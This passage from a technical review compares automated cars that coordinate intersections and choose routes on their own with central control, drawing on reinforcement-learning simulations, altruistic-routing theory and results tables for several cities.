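| Queue length and average waiting time for each movement | 16 | Radio messages from other automated cars |

The eight movements are straight ahead and left from each of the four approaches. A stopped automated car reports how long it has waited and estimates the queue by dividing its distance from the crossing by 5 metres, so a car 20 metres away reports a queue of four. Only cars within 30 metres report, so the estimate cannot exceed six vehicles per lane. A queue made up only of human drivers goes unreported. If half of all cars are automated, a quarter of two-car queues go unreported for this reason.

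A fixed rule prevents conflicts. A car that has chosen to go may enter only if no vehicle in the crossing has a conflicting path. If several automated cars with conflicting paths choose to go, the one with the highest score enters and the others wait. The score averages waiting time and queue length, so this step also depends on radio messages, including the other cars' decisions. Equal scores would need a tie-break, such as the vehicle number.

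None of the three learning algorithms that Wang and colleagues tried reduced waiting times when trained without the rule. Cars trained with it learned to avoid most conflicts themselves, and fewer than 3 per cent of their decisions conflicted when all vehicles were automated. The shared ranking of cars is a form of explicit coordination, although Wang and colleagues describe the cars as deciding independently and without such coordination.

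The table shows how average waiting times changed compared with the city's own signal programme at the four intersections used in training.

| Share of vehicles automated | I | II | III | IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +15% | −42% | +41% | +16% |
| 60% | 0% | −49% | +3% | −8% |
| 70% | −26% | −49% | −3% | −10% |
| 80% | −33% | −52% | −13% | −44% |
| 100% | −42% | −53% | −22% | −67% |

At three of the four intersections, automated cars had to make up 60 or 70 per cent of traffic to match the lights. Wang and colleagues also report that 5 per cent was enough to prevent congestion at intersection I, but the comparison there is with no control, and they counted traffic as congested only when its average speed fell below 1 m/s. A smaller fleet may be of more practical use during a power cut. When the lights failed in the simulation, traffic with only human drivers locked up within 15 minutes,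 but it kept moving when half the vehicles were automated.

Waiting time here includes only the time that vehicles stand still in the last 30 metres before the crossing, so it can leave out part of a long queue under either kind of control.

### Fourteen intersections together

*Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applied much the same controller to a network of 14 intersections in Colorado Springs. Automated cars controlled traffic at some intersections, and traffic lights controlled it at the rest. Each car again received the queue length and average waiting time for every direction, and whether vehicles from that direction were inside the intersection. With traffic lights at all 14 intersections, vehicles waited 6.17 seconds on average. The table gives the average wait in seconds for the mixed arrangements.

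| Intersections managed by cars | 40% automated | 50% automated | 80% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.89 | 5.86 | 5.76 |
| 4 | 6.90 | 6.63 | 5.91 |
| 6 | 6.43 | 7.92 | 6.31 |
| 8 | 5.74 | 6.11 | 5.09 |
| 10 | 5.94 | 7.02 | 5.95 |

The best result, 5.09 seconds, is 17.5 per cent below the figure for traffic lights, although Liu and colleagues round this to 20 per cent. The number of vehicles that reached their destinations in 500 seconds rose from 454 to 493. But this was the best of 25 combinations, and vehicles waited longer than with lights in six of the 15 shown here.

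The results also follow no steady pattern. With six intersections under the cars' control, waits were longer at 50 per cent automation than at 40. Liu and colleagues suspect they chose unsuitable intersections for that arrangement. Differences in how well training went could also have contributed.

Shorter waits did not always mean that more vehicles got through an intersection. In the best arrangement, the average wait at intersection 5 fell from 9.74 to 8.83 seconds, but the number of vehicles passing through it fell from 515 to 437. Fewer vehicles may have arrived, or some may have been queuing more than 30 metres away.

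### How distributed these systems are

In both Colorado Springs studies, each automated car makes its own decision, but much of the information it uses is shared. If every message arrives, all the automated cars at a crossing have the same queue data and ranking, so each in effect works out the instruction a manager would have sent it. A manager with cameras might do better, because it could count the human drivers that the cars' reports miss. The advantage of distributed control is that it needs no equipment at the crossing and keeps working when the power there fails.

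Fan and colleagues compared the two approaches in one simulation, with half the vehicles automated. They retrained the controller of Wang and colleagues and compared it with a simple first-come, first-served rule based on Dresner and Stone's work. About 92 per cent of vehicles got across under each system. Crossings took 53 seconds with the learned controller and 58 seconds with the rule. The learned controller caused no collisions, while 1.2 per cent of vehicles were involved in collisions under the rule. The comparison did not test the full reservation system, because the rule did not reserve individual tiles and half the drivers could not take part in it.

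Neither Wang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report a test without the shared queue data. Wang and colleagues came closest by simulating lost messages. In the worst case, each message passed through three radio links and each link failed 20 per cent of the time, so only $0.8^3$, or 51 per cent, of messages arrived. With 60 per cent of vehicles automated, waiting times increased, but they still considered them acceptable. The policy may therefore not need precise queue lengths, though half the messages could still be enough to show which approach is busiest.

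The only test that removed shared information was Fan and colleagues' experiment without shared intentions, in which collisions became more frequent. The cars still received other vehicles' positions and speeds by radio, so the test measures only the effect of the messages that help cars choose different actions. Even with those messages, a local check changed 20 to 25 per cent of the cars' initial choices late in training. To measure the value of the queue data, researchers would have to retrain the cars without those 16 numbers and base the ranking on something else, such as vehicle numbers.

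## Route choice: central assignment against independent altruistic vehicles

A driver who takes the quickest route ignores the delay this causes to everyone else on it. An automated car could take that delay into account, and in theory a fleet of such cars would not need a central controller to coordinate their routes.

### Own travel time and everyone's travel time

When all drivers minimise their own travel time, traffic settles into a user equilibrium, in which nobody can arrive sooner by changing route. In a system optimum, the total travel time of all vehicles is as low as possible, even if some could arrive sooner by another route.

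An altruistic vehicle, one that minimises everyone's total, compares routes by their marginal cost. For a road with traffic flow $f$ and travel time $t(f)$, this is

$$m(f) = t(f) + f\,t'(f).$$

The first term is the vehicle's own travel time. The second is the total delay that extra traffic causes everyone on the road, where $t'(f)$ is the added time per journey for each unit of extra traffic and $f$ is the traffic on the road. The marginal cost of a route is the sum of the marginal costs of its roads.

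Suppose 1,000 vehicles can choose between two roads. The first always takes an hour. The second takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of the traffic uses it, so each extra vehicle adds about $2x$ hours to the total travel time. Selfish drivers all choose the second road, because it is never slower than the first, and everyone's journey takes an hour. An altruistic vehicle chooses the second road only while $2x$ is below the one hour it would add by taking the first, so only while the second road carries less than half of the traffic.

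If 30 per cent of vehicles are altruistic, those 300 take the fixed road. The 700 human drivers on the other road take 42 minutes each, and the average travel time is $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.79$ hours. An altruistic vehicle that switched roads would save 18 minutes, but it would delay each of the 700 drivers by 3.6 seconds, or 42 minutes in total.

| Altruistic vehicles | Traffic on the variable road | Time on that road | Average time |
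|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 60 min | 1 h |
| 10% | 90% | 54 min | 0.91 h |
| 30% | 70% | 42 min | 0.79 h |
| 50% | 50% | 30 min | 0.75 h |
| 80% | 50% | 30 min | 0.75 h |

When altruistic vehicles make up at least 50 per cent of traffic, they split between the roads so that each road carries half of the traffic. This is the system optimum, so the average travel time can't fall further. Up to 50 per cent, human drivers get all the benefit, while the altruistic vehicles still take an hour.

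### Why a central planner does no better

Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, compared altruistic vehicles that choose separately with a central planner that routes the whole fleet to minimise everyone's total travel time. They proved that both arrangements have the same equilibria, under these assumptions:

- Each vehicle is a negligible part of the traffic, and the number of journeys is fixed.
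- The travel time on a road depends only on the total traffic on it and never falls as traffic grows.
- Travel time is convex in traffic, so each additional vehicle adds at least as much delay as the one before.
- The planner and the human drivers choose at the same time, each taking the other's routes as given.

Human drivers behave the same way under both arrangements, so the proof only has to compare the fleet's choices. Moving a small amount of traffic $\varepsilon$ from route $p$ to route $q$ changes the total travel time by about $\varepsilon\,(M_q - M_p)$, where $M$ is the marginal cost of a route. Separate altruistic vehicles stop changing routes when no such move would lower the total. If travel times are convex, the total is also convex in the fleet's traffic, so an assignment that no small move can improve has the lowest possible total, and the planner would choose it too. Conversely,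 under the planner's best plan, no vehicle can lower the total by switching routes.

Without convexity, vehicles that choose separately can get stuck. Suppose all vehicles are altruistic and two identical roads each take 10 minutes with up to 40 per cent of the traffic, but 20 minutes with 45 per cent or more. If traffic is split equally, every journey takes 20 minutes, and no single vehicle can reduce the average by changing roads. A planner could move a tenth of all the traffic at once and cut the average to 16 minutes.

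### When altruistic vehicles help, harm or change nothing

For these results, Yi and Wei assume that the travel time on each road is $kf^n + b$, with the same exponent $n$ for every road. Under this assumption, altruistic vehicles never raise total travel time on parallel roads, or on several sets of parallel roads in series. They replace human drivers on some roads without pushing the remaining drivers onto other roads.

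Selfish routing is already optimal if all routes take equally long when empty. The delay a vehicle imposes on others is then $n$ times the delay it suffers from traffic on every route, so selfish drivers and altruistic vehicles rank the routes identically.

Altruistic vehicles can increase total travel time when they take a route that human drivers avoid. In one of Yi and Wei's example networks, their formulas give a travel time of 13.89 units on each of the three routes that human drivers use. A direct road takes 18.3 units when empty, so a vehicle that switches to it loses 4.41 units. If all other drivers kept their routes, the vehicle could save them a combined 4.89 units by leaving the route where its departure helps most, so an altruistic vehicle switches. But human drivers then change routes to use the space it left, which reduces the saving to 4.38 units, slightly less than the vehicle's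 own loss.

The harm in this network is tiny, with the total rising by roughly 0.1 per cent at most while up to about 5 per cent of vehicles are altruistic. It still shows a limit of the theorem, whose planner also takes human routes as given and so makes the same mistake. A planner that anticipated drivers' reactions could avoid raising the total, because it could always route its vehicles as human drivers would. Central control could therefore still have an advantage if it came with a good model of human drivers.

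### What each vehicle has to know

An altruistic vehicle cannot choose its route from travel times alone, such as those a navigation app provides. Suppose two roads currently take 42 and 60 minutes. If the 42-minute road is long and nearly empty, the vehicle should take it. If it is the variable road from the earlier example, carrying 70 per cent of the traffic, the vehicle should take the 60-minute road. To tell these cases apart, the vehicle needs to know the flow on each road and how quickly delay grows with flow. No car can measure these from its own position, so even a vehicle that chooses its own route needs information about the whole system.

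A standard formula could reduce the data a car needs. Planners often use the US Bureau of Public Roads function, in which delay grows with the fourth power of traffic. The total delay one more car adds for the others is then four times the difference between the current and the empty-road travel time. If a road takes 20 minutes when empty and 23 now, one more car delays the others by about 12 minutes in total. A car could calculate this from live travel times and a map, but the result would be only as accurate as the formula.

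Vehicles with the same information can also all make the same choice, as at an intersection. Suppose all 1,000 vehicles are altruistic and choose a road each morning based on the previous day's traffic. If the variable road was empty yesterday, they all take it today and all avoid it tomorrow. The average travel time stays at one hour, although a planner could have reduced it to 0.75 hours on the first day. Yi and Wei note that their theorem concerns only equilibrium outcomes, so it does not guarantee that separate vehicles will reach an equilibrium. They might if only a few reconsidered their route each day.

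### Fleets that learn their routes

Rafał Kucharski's group at Jagiellonian University in Kraków has simulated automated cars that learn their routes by reinforcement learning. These cars drive just like human-driven ones, so any difference comes from route choice. In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) began with 22 drivers and two routes. When everyone took the shorter route, journeys averaged 53.1 seconds, and a single automated car quickly learned to take it too.

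With ten cars learning at once, five of the seven algorithms never settled on the best route. Average journey times rose to between 67 and 72 seconds, and human drivers lost about as much time as the automated cars. The other two algorithms ended at 54.0 and 57.4 seconds, but only after training equivalent to years of commuting. Each car was trying to learn the best response to nine others that kept changing their behaviour. Centralised versions of these two algorithms sometimes learned faster, but both ended at 75.2 seconds in this test. Psarou and colleagues also warn that centralisation would require travellers to share their destinations.

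*URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) tested four algorithms on models of two French towns and the German city of Ingolstadt, with 40 per cent of vehicles automated. Before choosing a route, each automated car received the route choices of vehicles that had set off earlier. The table gives average travel times in minutes for all vehicles, using the best of three training runs for each algorithm.

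| Network | Human drivers only | Best learned fleet | Worst learned fleet | Automated cars take the route that is fastest when empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Arnoult | 3.15 | 3.20 | 3.34 | 3.15 |
| Provins | 2.80 | 2.88 | 2.96 | 2.81 |
| Ingolstadt | 4.21 | 4.36 | 4.45 | 4.29 |

Every learned fleet made average journeys longer, and Akman and colleagues report that human drivers lost time in all cases. The fixed rule in the last column, which needs only a map, did better than all four algorithms on every network. The cars therefore gained nothing from the shared information, probably because they did not learn how to use it.

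Central training didn't reliably help either. The best algorithm in Saint-Arnoult and Ingolstadt used it but was the worst in Provins. The comparison is also uneven, because central training was meant to shorten the whole fleet's journeys, while each of the other cars was trained to shorten only its own.

Learning fleets do not always fail. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) replaced about a third of 1,200 drivers in a model of Csömör, a small Hungarian town, with learning cars. They tested six rewards, from selfish to malicious, and the automated cars shortened their journeys by up to 5 per cent. Whenever the reward included a car's own travel time, the automated cars were faster than the human drivers.

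### Adding other people's delay to the reward

The Kraków group then changed each car's reward to include the delay it causes others, much as the merging cars had combined selfish and collective rewards. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, measured this delay by removing one car and running the simulated day again. On the two-route network, human drivers' average time was 51 or 52 seconds with the new reward, compared with 61 to 70 when the cars were selfish. The automated cars were faster too. On that network the shorter route is best for each car and for everyone, so the extra term mainly helped the cars to learn. With ten automated cars among 111 vehicles in Saint-Arnoult, the new reward saved about 5 seconds out of a combined travel time of 27,494 seconds, a negligible amount.

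A larger test had clearer results. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, used this reward for car $i$:

$$r_i = -e_i - \beta\,m_i.$$

Here $e_i$ is the car's own travel time and $m_i$ is the total delay it causes to others. With $\beta = 0$ the car is selfish, and with $\beta = 1$ it minimises the full marginal cost. In Ingolstadt, with 40 per cent of vehicles automated, selfish cars cut their journey times by 3.7 per cent and increased those of human drivers by 1.7 per cent. With $\beta = 0.1$, the increase for human drivers fell to 1.1 per cent, the automated cars saved slightly more time, and the overall saving rose from 0.5 to 0.9 per cent.

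Raising $\beta$ to 0.2 reduced the overall saving to about 0.4 per cent, although it moved the reward closer to the true marginal cost. Yi and Wei's results allow for such harm in mixed traffic, but poor learning is at least as likely a cause, because $m_i$ sums small changes in about a thousand other journeys and is therefore noisy.

Selfish cars lost time in Ingolstadt in the *URB* tests but saved time in the later tests. In the later tests, they received estimated travel times for each route, which may be easier to use than information about other vehicles' choices. They also learned with a different algorithm and trained for longer, so the improvement can't be credited to the information alone.

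The cars need $m_i$ only in training, but calculating it for about 414 automated cars over 10,000 training days took 4.1 million additional simulations. Applying the social reward only to the 40 per cent of cars with the most influence on traffic cut the number to about 2.4 million, including those needed to identify these cars. Human drivers then lost 1.25 per cent.

When only the most influential 10 per cent had the social reward, their journeys became 0.2 per cent longer than before automation, while those of the selfish automated cars became 4.2 per cent shorter. The owners of the altruistic cars would have good reason to switch the setting off.

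### A central operator with its own aims

The theorem assumes a planner that wants to minimise everyone's travel time, but a commercial operator may not. *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2025) simulates a centrally routed fleet on two routes, with an operator that can predict human drivers' choices perfectly. When the operator minimised only its own vehicles' travel time, a small fleet saved time but slowed human drivers down. Once the fleet exceeded about a quarter of the traffic, human drivers saved time too, and more than the fleet did. A larger fleet suffers more of the delay it causes, so minimising its own travel time comes closer to minimising everyone's.

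When the researchers also let travellers switch between driving themselves and joining the fleet, the operator won the largest market share by deliberately lengthening human drivers' journeys. A later mathematical study, *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025), found that an operator might do best by varying its routing unpredictably when travellers differ in how much they like automated driving. It might crowd one route on some days and another on the rest. Only the operator knows the day's pattern in advance, so human drivers cannot pick the faster route, and some join the fleet for a better average journey. Requiring operators to publish their planned routing each morning would probably weaken this strategy, because human drivers could then avoid the crowded route.
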